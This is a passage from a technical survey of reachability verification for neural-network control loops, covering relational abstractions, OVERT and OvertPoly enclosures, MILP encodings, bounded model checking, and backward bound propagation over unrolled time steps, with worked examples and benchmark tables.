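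Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari used relations to make analysis faster. They observed that existing tools repeatedly analysed the same differential equation for slightly different sets of states. They compare this to a program analyser that re-analyses a function at every call instead of summarising it once and reusing the summary. A relation is such a summary, but it can lose precision, and it doubles the number of variables because it describes both an old and a new state. They then applied existing methods for discrete systems to the relations, including bounded model checking, which joins copies of the transition relation over a fixed number of steps and searches for a violation. The unrolled analysis of a neural feedback system has the same structure.

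These relations allow any amount of time to pass, but a digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals. *Timed Relational Abstractions for Sampled Data Control Systems*, by Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari, gives an example of a controller that stabilises its plant when it acts every 0.1 seconds but not every 0.5 seconds. The paper therefore defines a relation R(x, u, x') that contains every state x' the plant can reach from x after exactly one sampling period with the control input u held constant. OVERT's relation for a single step has the same form. Zutshi and colleagues consider plants that follow linear differential equations with constant terms, and their controllers are ordinary programs rather than neural networks.

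Tiwari's *HybridSAL Relational Abstracter* defines an abstract system as a relational abstraction of a concrete one if both have the same states and the abstract system permits every transition of the concrete one. Other abstraction tools for hybrid systems instead merge states into groups. Tiwari's tool could not handle nonlinear differential equations. OVERT, which Sidrane and colleagues first presented in 2019, handles nonlinear plants, but only in discrete time. Their 2021 preprint uses the term "relational abstraction" but does not cite the 2011 paper, so the similarity between the methods is clearer than whether one derives from the other.

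The 2011 relations hold over the whole region in which a differential equation applies, so a verifier computes them once. OVERT derives new ones at every step, which takes more computation but lets it fit the bounds to the current range of states.

### Polyhedral enclosures

OVERT turns a function of several variables into a chain of small constraints that the solver has to work through. Akinwande and colleagues developed OvertPoly to bound such a function directly, over the space of all its inputs. It uses OVERT's secants and tangents to bound functions of one variable and combines these bounds into a polyhedral enclosure.

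OvertPoly builds the enclosure on a grid. For a function of two variables, the grid contains every combination of a few values chosen for each variable. OvertPoly stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point, then divides the area into triangles whose corners are grid points. Inside each triangle, linear interpolation between the corners gives a lower and an upper surface, and the function must lie between them. With three variables, the triangles become tetrahedra; the general term for these shapes is simplices.

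A rectangle can be cut into two triangles along either diagonal, and the two cuts give slightly different interpolated surfaces. Akinwande and colleagues therefore require the enclosure to hold for every Delaunay triangulation, which is one where no grid point lies inside the circle through the corners of any triangle. Both cuts qualify because all four corners of a rectangle lie on one circle.

To bound the car's speed times the cosine of its heading, OvertPoly first bounds the cosine as a function of the heading alone. It extends this bound to both variables by giving it the same value at every speed, and treats the speed in the same way. It then adds grid points until both bounds use the same grid, and interpolates the bounds' values at the added points. Akinwande and colleagues prove that the bounds remain valid after both the extension and the interpolation.

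To add two bounded functions, it is enough to add their lower bounds together and their upper bounds together at each grid point, because the sum of two linear functions is linear. Multiplication is harder because the product of two linear functions may not be linear. For example, the product of x and 1 − x is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1 but 0.25 at x = 0.5, so multiplying only the endpoint values would miss the increase between them.

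OvertPoly's basic rule for products avoids the problem by using conservative bounds. In each grid cell, it multiplies the ranges of the two factors and uses the result to bound the product over the whole cell. At a grid point shared by several cells, it keeps the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. For x y on the unit square, with grid values 0, 0.5 and 1 for each variable, the centre belongs to all four cells. Its bounds are therefore 0 and 1, although the true value there is 0.25.

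A tighter option for products of two variables is the McCormick envelope, a set of four linear inequalities. On the unit square they say that z = x y satisfies

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x + y − 1,  z ≤ x,  z ≤ y.

At the centre, McCormick envelopes limit z to between 0 and 0.5 without any subdivision. Akinwande and colleagues compared them with the basic rule on five steps of the car. The envelopes made the final set 56% smaller, and the run took 24 seconds instead of 20. The researchers expect the benefit to grow over longer horizons because errors accumulate from step to step.

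### Encoding an enclosure

A mixed-integer program describes a point in the enclosure as a weighted average of grid points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. One binary variable per simplex indicates whether the point lies in it, and only the corners of the chosen simplex may have non-zero weights. Applying the same weights to the stored lower and upper values gives the limits on the function's output.

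The number of binary variables grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five values per variable, a function of two variables has 25 grid points and 32 triangles. A function of three variables has 125 grid points and 384 tetrahedra, if OvertPoly cuts each cube into six. Akinwande and colleagues consider this encoding problematic beyond three variables.

They also tested a compact encoding that gives each simplex a binary code number. It needs only 5 binary variables for the 32 triangles and 9 for the 384 tetrahedra. But every simplex has its own set of weights, so the number of continuous variables rises from 25 to 96 for the triangles and from 125 to 1,536 for the tetrahedra. The compact encoding reduced the running time from 520 to 354 seconds on the cart with the rotating weight, and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds on the car. They conclude from these moderate savings that the number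 of binary variables is probably not the main reason for long solving times.

OvertPoly saves time by leaving out unnecessary constraints. It builds a separate program for each state variable's update and records which updates depend on which others. When it bounds a variable, it includes only the programs relevant to that variable. This is safe because dropping a constraint cannot shrink the resulting set. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark, in which a car follows another at a safe distance, this cut the time from 186 to 12 seconds. That system has six state variables, but each update depends on only two or three of them. On the pendulum, the time fell from 2.6 to 1.1 seconds.

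CLIPPER, a later tool, works with an affine version of these enclosures.

### How OvertPoly compares with OVERT

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the software package that runs OVERT's verification, and CORA on the same computer. CORA carries curved sets through the plant and the controller one step at a time, and trades precision for speed. The table gives each tool's running time and the volume of its final set.

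| System | Steps | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.1 s, 0.0527 | 0.7 s, 0.0524 | 0.7 s, 1.84 |
| Cruise control | 50 | 12 s, 0.0134 | 111 s, 0.0132 | 4.8 s, 684,000 |
| Cart | 20 | 562 s, 0.666 | 984 s, 0.643 | no proof, 603 |
| Car | 50 | 3,941 s, 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 16,348 s, 9.78 × 10⁻⁶ | crashed |

OvertPoly and OVERTVerify verified all four systems. OVERTVerify always returned the smallest set, and OvertPoly was faster on everything except the pendulum. On the first three systems, their sets differed in volume by at most about 4%. On the car, OvertPoly was four times as fast, but its set was about 60% larger. CORA proved the cruise control property despite its enormous set because the property depends on only some of the state variables.

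OvertPoly and OVERTVerify both joined ten steps at a time on the car, but bounded the other three systems one step at a time. The rows for those three systems therefore compare two ways of replacing the dynamics and don't measure the effect of unrolling.

The controller can affect verification time more than the plant does. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new network for the cart with the same architecture as the original, OvertPoly's time dropped from 562 seconds to 2, and OVERTVerify also took about 2 seconds. Extra constraints that tighten the controller's encoding cut the cart's time from 520 to 305 seconds but raised the car's from 1,949 to 2,285.

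The tools differed more clearly on new controllers for the car, with 250, 500 and 1,000 neurons. OvertPoly was four to seven times as fast, and its sets were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large. But these sets had volumes between 23 and 54, while the car's goal set has a volume of about 0.035. If the volumes are for the final step, as in the table, neither tool's final set fits inside the goal set, so the runs compare speed and looseness rather than successful proofs.

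The hardest test for the enclosures was a simplified aircraft with six state variables, whose update multiplies several of them together. Akinwande and colleagues trained a ReLU controller for it because OvertPoly does not support the original controller's sigmoid activations. They joined between 1 and 20 steps. OVERTVerify took more than three hours with only three joined steps, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even with 20. But at 20 steps, OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller than OvertPoly's.

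## Exact queries over the unrolled horizon

Both the ReLU controller and the piecewise-linear relations can be encoded in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), so a verifier can write several steps of the loop as one MILP and let a solver search it case by case. The answer is exact only for the approximated system, so a violation the solver finds may be spurious.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

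Take a neuron with pre-activation y, output z = max(0, y) and a range [l, u] that crosses zero. OVERT and OvertPoly encode it in the manner of MIPVerify, an earlier tool for checking single networks. They add a binary variable b and four constraints:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ u b,  z ≤ y − l(1 − b).

If b is 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ y. Together with z ≥ y, this gives z = y, and the neuron is active. If b is 0, the constraint z ≤ u b becomes z ≤ 0, so z must be 0. Then z ≥ y gives y ≤ 0, and the neuron is inactive.

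A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because either z = y or z = 0 holds over its whole range. Tighter preliminary ranges make more neurons stable. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on TORA, the benchmark in which a rotating weight moves a cart on a spring. When they replaced OVERT's method for finding ranges with CROWN, a form of bound propagation, the number of unstable neurons fell from 126 to 53 and the running time by 13%. On the car benchmark, whose controller has only one hidden layer, five neurons were unstable with either method and the running time barely changed.

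If the solver lets b take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints allow exactly the triangle from the standard relaxation. For the neuron with range [−0.2, 0.4], the constraints at y = 0 are z ≤ 0.4b and z ≤ 0.2(1 − b). The largest z that satisfies both is about 0.13, which is the height of the triangle there. The solver starts from these triangles and fixes binary variables where the triangles are too loose for it to determine the answer.

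The triangle is the tightest relaxation in terms of y alone, but y is a weighted sum of several inputs, and constraints that use the individual inputs can be tighter. Suppose y = x1 + x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the true output z is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 1. The inequality z ≤ x2 + 1 holds for all possible inputs and removes this error. A neuron with n inputs has up to 2ⁿ such inequalities, too many to include. The extra constraints that sped up verification for TORA and slowed it for the car in Akinwande and colleagues' tests were the first 100 that their procedure generated.

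### Joining the steps

For the pendulum over k steps, the program contains the following constraints for each t from 0 to k − 1:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.2 v(t) + 0.8 u(t)

LB_t(θ(t)) ≤ v(t) ≤ UB_t(θ(t))

u(t) = c(θ(t), ω(t))

Here v(t) replaces the sine, and the last line stands for the controller's weighted sums and ReLU constraints. The program also contains the starting box, 1 ≤ θ(0) ≤ 1.2 and 0 ≤ ω(0) ≤ 0.2. The bounds LB_t and UB_t contain max and min operations, which OVERT encodes with binary variables, much as it encodes the ReLUs.

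Each step has its own neuron and binary variables, and the states connect the steps. For example, θ(1) and ω(1) are outputs of the first step and inputs to the second. Sidrane and colleagues note that each further step adds about the same number of constraints, although the search over binary variables can grow much faster in the worst case.

To find the box at step k, the solver minimises and maximises each state variable under these constraints. Each extra state variable therefore adds two optimisation problems, and all the problems differ only in their objective. In Sidrane and colleagues' tests, the cruise control system, with six state variables and 55 steps, took only 1.24 times as long as a pendulum with a 100-neuron controller and 25 steps.

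### Why the box uses the dual bound

While a solver minimises θ(k), it tracks the smallest θ(k) among the solutions found so far and the dual bound, a value that it has proved no solution can go below. The true minimum lies between the two.

Suppose the best solution so far has θ(k) = −0.10 and the dual bound is −0.12. OVERT sets the lower edge of the box at the dual bound, which can only make the box larger than necessary. Setting the edge at −0.10 could leave out a reachable state at −0.11, and any later analysis starting from that box would be unsound. For a maximum, the dual bound lies above the true value, so it is a safe upper edge. Sidrane and colleagues found that the gap between the best solution and the dual bound was small in practice and loosened the box only slightly.

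The dual bound also makes it safe to stop a slow solver early, since the bound reached by then is still a valid edge for the box. Some numerical risk remains because standard solvers compute the bound in floating-point arithmetic.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking tests whether a system can violate a property within k steps. It describes the system with a formula I(x), which holds for initial states, and a formula TR(x, x'), which holds when x' is a possible successor of x. The system can violate property P at step k exactly when the formula

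I(x(0)) ∧ TR(x(0), x(1)) ∧ … ∧ TR(x(k−1), x(k)) ∧ ¬P(x(k))

has a solution, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A feasibility query is this formula written as a MILP. For the pendulum, the verifier removes the objective and adds θ(k) ≤ −0.2167 to the joined constraints. The property permits an angle of exactly −0.2167, but MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities. The query therefore treats one safe value as unsafe, which cannot lead to a false proof.

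Some negated properties split into cases. TORA's first state variable must stay between −2 and 2, so the property fails if the variable is below −2 or above 2. The verifier can solve a separate query for each case or add a binary variable that selects the case.

A reach property fails only if a single trajectory misses the goal at every step up to T, so the query must require the state to be outside the goal at all of these steps. Suppose fast trajectories are in the goal at step 3 and leave it by step 4, while slow ones arrive at step 4. If the verifier checks each step separately, it finds a slow trajectory outside the goal at step 3 and a fast one outside at step 4, so it cannot prove the property. The joint query proves the property because it has no solution, as no trajectory is outside the goal at both steps. Sidrane and colleagues state the logical rule behind the joint query, but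 the procedure they outline for reach properties looks for a single step at which the goal condition holds.

A query's solution may be spurious. For the pendulum leaning at 1.1 radians, the true next velocity was about −0.522, but the two-segment bounds on the sine allowed −0.533. If a velocity of −0.53 or below counted as unsafe, the query would have a solution that the pendulum cannot follow. Bounds with more segments would rule it out.

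Sidrane and colleagues expect little difference between approximate and real counterexamples, because their bounds are tight. Their experiments hardly test this, because the real counterexamples they report are for three versions of the car, where every trajectory from the starting box misses the goal.

### Lengthening the query one step at a time

OVERT first checks whether the system can break the property at step 1. If it cannot, OVERT adds another copy of the loop and checks step 2, and so on. The pendulum needs 25 queries, and the last one joins 25 copies. Every query starts from the original initial box.

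OVERT cannot begin with the longest query because it needs a range for the angle at each step to bound the sine. After each query, it therefore computes the next one-step box and the next sine bounds over that box. The boxes serve only as domains for these bounds, so the proof can succeed even though the boxes alone are too loose to prove the pendulum's property.

The procedure stops as soon as a query has a solution. By then OVERT has ruled out violations at all earlier steps, so no shorter counterexample exists.

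Feasibility queries can take far less time than computing boxes, even when they join more steps. For the largest TORA controller, with 300 neurons, computing the boxes took more than 18 hours, while the queries took less than 9 minutes. The box computation restarted every five steps, whereas the last query joined all 15. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the controller's wide layers make the optimisation problems especially slow. The generous safety limit may also speed up the queries. The first state variable starts between 0.6 and 0.7 and only has to stay below 2. A solver can discard a whole group of cases once it shows that none of them reaches 2, but it has to compare them more closely to find the exact maximum.

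Both approaches proved the same properties in these experiments. Sidrane and colleagues recommend feasibility queries unless the user needs an explicit set.

### The comparison with dReal

Sidrane and colleagues also compared OVERT with dReal, a general-purpose solver for formulas with nonlinear functions over the real numbers. They wrote a program to translate the bounded model checking problems into dReal's input format, and allowed 12 hours for each problem.

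| Problem | Steps | ReLUs in the longest query | OVERT | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 25 | 1,250 | 77 s | no answer within 12 hours |
| TORA | 15 | 1,125 | 79 s | 12,655 s |

Both tools proved the TORA property, but OVERT was about 160 times as fast. On the pendulum it was at least 560 times as fast. Sidrane and colleagues conclude that general nonlinear solvers do not scale to neural networks. They give a similar reason for not using existing nonlinear model checkers, which would expand every ReLU into an either-or condition at the start.

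The comparison covers two problems with small controllers, and dReal is not designed for systems that evolve over time. The result supports specialised solvers in general more than MILP in particular. Sidrane and colleagues built a first version of OVERT on Reluplex, a solver made for ReLU networks, and found the MILP version faster, but they report no times for the Reluplex version.

Methods that compute explicit sets can also end up with too many sets to track. On TORA, NNV was tracking nearly 2 million polytopes by step 8 because ReLUs kept splitting its sets, and it did not finish within 12 hours. A MILP leaves these cases implicit, and the solver examines a case separately only if it cannot rule out a whole group containing that case.

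### Earlier neural versions and controllers with memory

Part of this work grew out of the verification of software agents. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) draws many of its references from that field. Akintunde and colleagues (2018) encoded ReLUs with binary variables in a big-M formulation. Their encoding has a looser relaxation than MIPVerify's because it uses a large constant M instead of each neuron's own bounds. Sidrane and colleagues count the 2018 paper among the works that either assume a piecewise-linear plant or fit a model to data.

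Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe how Akintunde and colleagues extended the approach. One paper covered several agents with feed-forward networks, and another covered a single agent with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps. Both handled only properties over a fixed number of steps.

A recurrent controller takes an observation o and a memory h and returns an action and a new memory h'. In an unrolled program, the memory connects one step to the next, just as the plant's state does. Akintunde and colleagues rewrote the recurrent network as an equivalent feed-forward one, whose size grew rapidly with the number of steps. Hosseini and Lomuscio later encoded the recurrent network directly as a MILP, but many of the resulting problems were still too hard to solve.

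Hosseini and colleagues extend the direct encoding to several agents in an uncertain environment. Before solving the MILP, they use bound propagation to find ranges at every step, which lets them fix some of the binary variables. They report shorter times than the previous best method on every instance, by up to a factor of ten.

They also prove that the problem is decidable over a fixed number of steps if finitely many linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe the environment, the controllers and the initial states, because there are then only finitely many cases to check. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable in general, but two methods can still settle some instances. One searches for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier state and so can repeat forever. A lasso that never enters the goal set disproves a reach property. The other method looks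 for an inductive invariant, a set that contains the initial states and that no step can leave. If the set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe at all times.

### Reusing encodings in job schedulers

A long query does not always need a full new copy of the network for each step. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) studied Decima, a neural network that decides which work a computing cluster runs next. Each job is a graph whose nodes are stages of work and whose edges show which stages depend on the results of others. The network passes messages along the edges to compute a list of numbers for each stage, and then a score. The cluster starts the available stage with the highest score, and the jobs' data change before the next decision.

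Decima and the cluster it schedules form a feedback loop, with the cluster as the plant. Wu and colleagues consider clusters that receive no new jobs and update the stages' data by linear rules. Decima's activation functions are leaky ReLUs, which are piecewise linear. A MILP can therefore describe the whole loop exactly, so any counterexample it finds is one the loop can actually produce.

The property tested was strategy-proofness over five decisions. If the scheduler would not choose a job in the next five decisions, the job's owner should not be able to change that by overstating its size, here by up to a factor of ten. Wu and colleagues' tool, vegas, builds possible sequences of decisions one step at a time, solving queries to find which stages could follow each partial sequence.

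These queries must also include the conditions that led to the earlier decisions. If the scheduler chose stage 4 over stage 1 at the first step, stage 4 must have scored at least as high as stage 1. Without these conditions, vegas explores sequences that cannot occur, and in one case it explored 203 when only two were possible.

The simplest way to include the conditions is to add another copy of the whole network at every step. In Wu and colleagues' single-step tests, one copy had 140 layers and, for five jobs, typically almost 6,000 leaky ReLUs. But the graphs of different jobs are not connected, so no messages pass between them. A scheduling decision usually changes the data of only a few jobs. For the other jobs, message passing has the same inputs and results as before, so vegas reuses their message-passing variables and adds new ones only for the jobs that changed. Wu and colleagues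 call this a proof-transfer encoding.

They compared three encodings on 55 benchmarks with a limit of two hours each, and counted each timeout as two hours in the averages.

| Encoding | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 350 s | 0 |
| Full copy for every step | 3,582 s | 15 |
| Proof transfer | 1,129 s | 0 |

Encoding only the current step was the fastest, but it explored impossible sequences in 30 of the 55 benchmarks. Of those 30, it proved strategy-proofness in 19 and could not disprove it in any. Proof transfer settled all 30, with 22 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

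For the pendulum's controller, however, the verifier has to encode the whole network again at each step, because the first layer takes both the angle and the velocity as inputs, and both generally change.

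## Linear relaxations of the unrolled graph

The search over binary variables can take up much of the work of solving a mixed-integer program. A verifier can avoid this search by keeping only linear constraints, which are the triangle around each unstable ReLU and linear upper and lower bounds on each nonlinear term of the plant. It can pass these constraints to a linear-programming solver or combine them by substitution, as the CROWN family of verifiers does in backward bound propagation. Both methods give valid bounds, but these may be too loose for a proof, and their tightness depends heavily on the preliminary ranges.

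### Substituting backwards from the last step

Backward bound propagation starts from a quantity at the last step and rewrites it in terms of earlier and earlier quantities, until only the initial state and the disturbances remain. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure for any computation graph without cycles, which includes an unrolled loop. The verifier substitutes linear operations exactly and replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear bound. For a lower bound on the final quantity, it uses the lower bound of each term with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of each term with a negative one.

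In the two-state example, x1(t+1) = x1(t) − x2(t) and x2(t+1) = ReLU(x1(t)), with x1(0) between 0 and 1 and x2(0) = 0. Suppose we want a lower bound on x1(4). The last update is

x1(4) = x1(3) − x2(3).

Here x2(3) is the ReLU of x1(2), and the stepwise range of x1(2) is [−1, 1]. Because x2(3) has the coefficient −1, the verifier uses the upper side of the triangle, x2(3) ≤ 0.5 x1(2) + 0.5:

x1(4) ≥ x1(3) − 0.5 x1(2) − 0.5.

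The equation x1(3) = x1(2) − x2(2) is linear, so substituting it adds no error:

x1(4) ≥ 0.5 x1(2) − x2(2) − 0.5.

The term x1(2) entered this expression twice, once through x1(3) and once through the ReLU. The verifier adds the two coefficients, 1 and −0.5, before it goes further back. The two remaining ReLUs have inputs in [0, 1], so they are always active, and x2(2) = x1(1) and x2(1) = x1(0). Substituting these and the two linear updates gives

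x1(4) ≥ −x1(0) + 0.5 x2(0) − 0.5.

The verifier then evaluates the expression over the initial set, using the upper end of a variable's range if its coefficient is negative and the lower end if it is positive. With x1(0) = 1 and x2(0) = 0, the lower bound is −1.5. The true minimum is −1, and the stepwise boxes gave −3. A similar pass for the upper bound gives 0, which is exact.

All of the remaining error comes from x2(3), which is 0 for every starting state, although the triangle allows it to reach 0.5.

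The same procedure works for a physical plant. Suppose we want a lower bound on the pendulum's velocity after two steps, ω(2), which equals ω(1) + 0.2 sin θ(1) + 0.8 u(1), where θ(1) lies between 1.0 and 1.22. The sine is concave over this range, so its secant is a lower bound, and rounding down slightly gives sin θ(1) ≥ 0.443 θ(1) + 0.398. Substituting back through the controller's layers turns the torque u(1) into a linear function of θ(1) and ω(1). The verifier then adds the coefficients of θ(1) from the sine and the controller before it evaluates the bound. If it bounded the two terms separately, it could combine the sine at an angle of 1.0 with the torque at an angle of 1.22, even though no single state has both angles.

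Li and colleagues compare this pass to the one that computes gradients during training. Both go backwards through the graph once and take a similar amount of time. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can run many passes in parallel.

### Linear programs and adjustable slopes

A linear program can use all the linear constraints at once. On the lower side of an unstable ReLU these are z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, where y is the neuron's input and z its output. A backward pass can substitute only one lower bound, which has the form

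z ≥ αy,

where the slope α is any number between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives the first constraint, a slope of 1 gives the second, and other slopes give a weighted average of the two. This bound follows from the two constraints, so over the same ranges a backward pass can never give a tighter result than the linear program.

The best slope depends on the property being verified. In the two-state example, x2(4) is the ReLU of x1(3), and the stepwise range of x1(3) is [−2, 1], so the neuron counts as unstable. The backward pass gives x2(4) ≥ α x1(3) = −α x1(0). A slope of α = 1 gives a lower bound of −1, while α = 0 gives the exact value, 0.

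Sometimes the best slope lies between 0 and 1. For example, a later layer might compute 2z − y from the pendulum neuron with the range [−0.2, 0.4]. This equals the absolute value of y, so its true minimum is 0. The backward pass replaces z with αy, which gives (2α − 1)y. The lower bound is then −0.4 for a slope of 0, −0.2 for a slope of 1, and 0 for a slope of 0.5. The linear program also returns 0, but doesn't require choosing a slope.

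α-CROWN, a version of CROWN, uses gradient steps to search for slopes that tighten the bound. It runs a backward pass, computes how the bound changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the verifier can stop after any number of gradient steps with a valid bound. Akinwande and colleagues, who use this method in CLIPPER, describe the optimised bounds as competitive with those of linear programs. In an unrolled graph, each copy of a neuron has its own slope because the range of its input changes from one time step to the next.

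The plant's nonlinear terms can also be relaxed in more than one way. For a product of two variables, the McCormick envelope gives two lower and two upper linear bounds. A linear program uses all four, while a backward pass uses, on each side, either one of the two bounds or a weighted average of them.

CLIPPER can also bound a whole function of several variables with one plane below it and one above. It starts from a polyhedral enclosure, which stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. The lower plane can have any slopes, and CLIPPER shifts it down until it lies on or below every stored lower value. For example, if those values are 0, 0.5 and 2 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the highest valid line with slope 1 is x − 0.5, which touches the enclosure at x = 1. CLIPPER optimises these slopes too.

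This is faster than relaxing each elementary operation separately, but looser. Akinwande and colleagues compared the two on the car benchmark, whose update multiplies speed by the sine and the cosine of the heading. At step 15, separate relaxations gave a set with less than a third of the volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. Both versions used 50 gradient steps and did not split the problem into cases.

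Neither better slopes nor a linear program tightens the bound of −1.5 on x1(4). The values x1(2) = 0 and x2(3) = 0.5 satisfy every constraint of the triangle, so a solver that uses the same range also returns −1.5. A tighter bound requires a narrower range for x1(2).

### Recomputing ranges from the unrolled graph

The verifier can find that narrower range by backward propagation, starting this time from x1(2):

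x1(2) = x1(1) − x2(1) = x1(0) − x2(0) − x1(0) = −x2(0) = 0.

In the unrolled graph, x1(1) and x2(1) are both functions of x1(0), so the two terms cancel. The recomputed range is a single point, so the ReLU needs no triangle relaxation and x2(3) is exactly 0. A new pass for x1(4) gives −x1(0), whose minimum over the initial set is −1.

The table compares the ranges of x1. The third column uses the unrolled graph, but draws its triangles over the stepwise ranges.

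| Step | Stepwise boxes | Unrolled, stepwise ranges | Unrolled, recomputed ranges | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | [−2, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] |
| 4 | [−3, 1] | [−1.5, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] |
| 5 | [−4, 1] | [−1.83, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] |

Suppose again that the safety claim is x1 ≥ −1.5 for four steps. Unrolling with the stepwise ranges is just enough to prove it. At step 5, the triangle for x2(4) adds error and the lower bound on x1 falls to about −1.83, so proving the same claim over five steps requires recomputed ranges.

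The verifier has to relax the neurons in order, starting with the earliest, whose inputs depend only on the initial state. It uses those relaxations to find the input ranges of the next neurons, and so on through the graph. To find each range, it treats the part of the graph that leads to the neuron as a separate graph whose output is the neuron's input. Li and colleagues call this the simplest and tightest way to obtain the ranges. It adds a lower and an upper bound computation for every neuron in every copy of the controller, so the number of computations grows with the horizon.

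In the example, recomputing the ranges makes the result exact because every neuron is stable over its new range. In general, some neurons are unstable even over their true ranges. Each of these still needs a triangle relaxation, and the resulting errors can add up over many steps.

### When unrolling cannot loosen the bounds

In all of these examples, the unrolled bounds are at least as tight as the stepwise ones. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for methods they call separable and show that it can fail for others. They state the theorem for systems in which a neural network computes the next state from the current state and a disturbance.

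The theorem covers methods that bound a quantity by solving an optimisation problem in which each node of the computation graph has constraints relating its output to its inputs. For a ReLU, these constraints may describe the triangle relaxation, the exact function encoded with a binary variable, or one line above the function and one below. The problem also includes the set of possible initial states and disturbances. A backward pass computes the exact solution of the version with one line above and one below each ReLU, without calling a solver.

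The constraints must also be separable, meaning that any extra variables used to describe one node are independent of those used for other nodes. For example, each unstable ReLU in a mixed-integer program has its own binary variable. Separability allows the verifier to cut the graph at an intermediate state and solve the two parts one after the other. The proof would not apply if an extra variable appeared in constraints on both sides of the cut.

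Both analyses must use the same relaxations and bound the state in the same directions. For boxes, this means bounding each state variable from below and above.

The theorem holds because every solution of the joined constraints from step 0 to step T gives a solution of the stepwise problem with the same final state. For any intermediate step t, the values up to step t satisfy the constraints for the first t steps. The stepwise analysis computed its box from the minimum and maximum of each state variable over all solutions of those constraints, so the state at step t lies inside the box. The values from step t onward satisfy the remaining constraints, so they solve the stepwise problem, which starts from the box.

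The stepwise problem may also have other solutions, because it can start from states in the box that no joined solution passes through. Its final states include all those of the unrolled problem, so its minimum cannot be higher and its maximum cannot be lower. Repeating the argument at every intermediate step shows that the unrolled set lies inside the stepwise one.

In Chen and colleagues' version of the proof, the stepwise problem has one copy of the variables for the later steps and another for each limit of the intermediate set. Setting every copy equal to the joined solution satisfies the stepwise problem. The stepwise analysis is looser when the copies can take different values, which corresponds to combining the extremes of different trajectories.

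The proof shows only that unrolling is no looser. The two results can be identical, and always are at step 1. The class includes mixed-integer and linear programs, all complete verifiers for ReLU networks, methods that solve the linear program through its dual, and backward bound propagation. The argument also applies to a physical plant such as the pendulum, as long as each nonlinear term has its own relaxation and both analyses use the same relaxations.

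That last condition can fail when a verifier recomputes the ranges. This isn't a problem for triangles, because a narrower range gives a triangle inside the old one. But if a backward pass chooses its slopes from the ranges, narrowing a range can loosen a bound at some points. Suppose a tool sets α to 1 when u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. Over [−1, 2] it uses z ≥ y, which gives a lower bound of 0.5 at y = 0.5. Narrowing the range to [−1, 0.8] switches the bound to z ≥ 0, which is looser at that point. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a backward pass with recomputed ranges is at least as tight as every earlier result.

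### A method that unrolling can make looser

Chen and colleagues found their counterexample with forward bound propagation, which starts from the initial state and bounds every later quantity above and below by linear functions of that state. They applied it to a ReLU network trained to imitate a two-variable oscillator without disturbances. Over two steps, the stepwise boxes were tighter than the unrolled ones, but with backward propagation on the same oscillator, the unrolled boxes were tighter.

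A made-up system shows how this can happen. It has two variables,

p(t+1) = ReLU(p(t)),  q(t+1) = ReLU(p(t)) − p(t),

and p starts between −1 and 1. After one step, p lies between 0 and 1, so the next ReLU does not change it, and q(2) is exactly 0.

A stepwise analysis with forward propagation finds this value. It starts the second step from the interval [0, 1] for p(1). The ReLU is active on that interval, so the analysis replaces ReLU(p(1)) with p(1), and the difference is 0.

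An unrolled analysis with forward propagation gives p(1) two linear bounds, 0 ≤ p(1) ≤ 0.5 p(0) + 0.5. ReLU(p(1)) has the same bounds, but the method no longer uses the fact that it equals p(1). To bound the difference between the two from above, the method subtracts the lower bound of one from the upper bound of the other. This gives 0.5 p(0) + 0.5, which can be as large as 1. The method finds the range [−1, 1] for q(2).

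Backward propagation on the unrolled graph starts from q(2), replaces the active ReLU with p(1), and gets p(1) − p(1) = 0 before using either linear bound. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover forward propagation because they could not find a separable optimisation problem that it solves.

### The cart-pole experiments

Chen and colleagues tested both analyses on a cart that balances a pole. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular speed. For the first test, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to imitate the whole closed loop in steps of 0.05 seconds. In the original loop, a nonlinear model predictive controller repeatedly planned a short sequence of actions. The initial set contained positions from 2.0 to 2.2 metres and pole angles from −0.174 to −0.104 radians, a spread of about four degrees.

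The verifier used linear programs with triangle relaxations and recomputed the neuron ranges as it went through the graph. The stepwise boxes quickly became too large to be useful, and Chen and colleagues plotted only eight steps of them. The unrolled boxes remained informative for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion. For the first eight steps, the unrolled analysis needed 161.3 seconds of solver time, about 52 times the 3.1 seconds needed for the stepwise analysis.

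The second test used backward bound propagation on a different model of the same system. The plant was a linear model plus a small tanh network that corrected its errors, and the controller was a separate ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons. At each step, a disturbance could change every state variable by up to 0.05. Unrolling again gave tighter boxes, but took 2.22 seconds compared with 1.01 without it. The test covered only three steps because both analyses became too loose after that.

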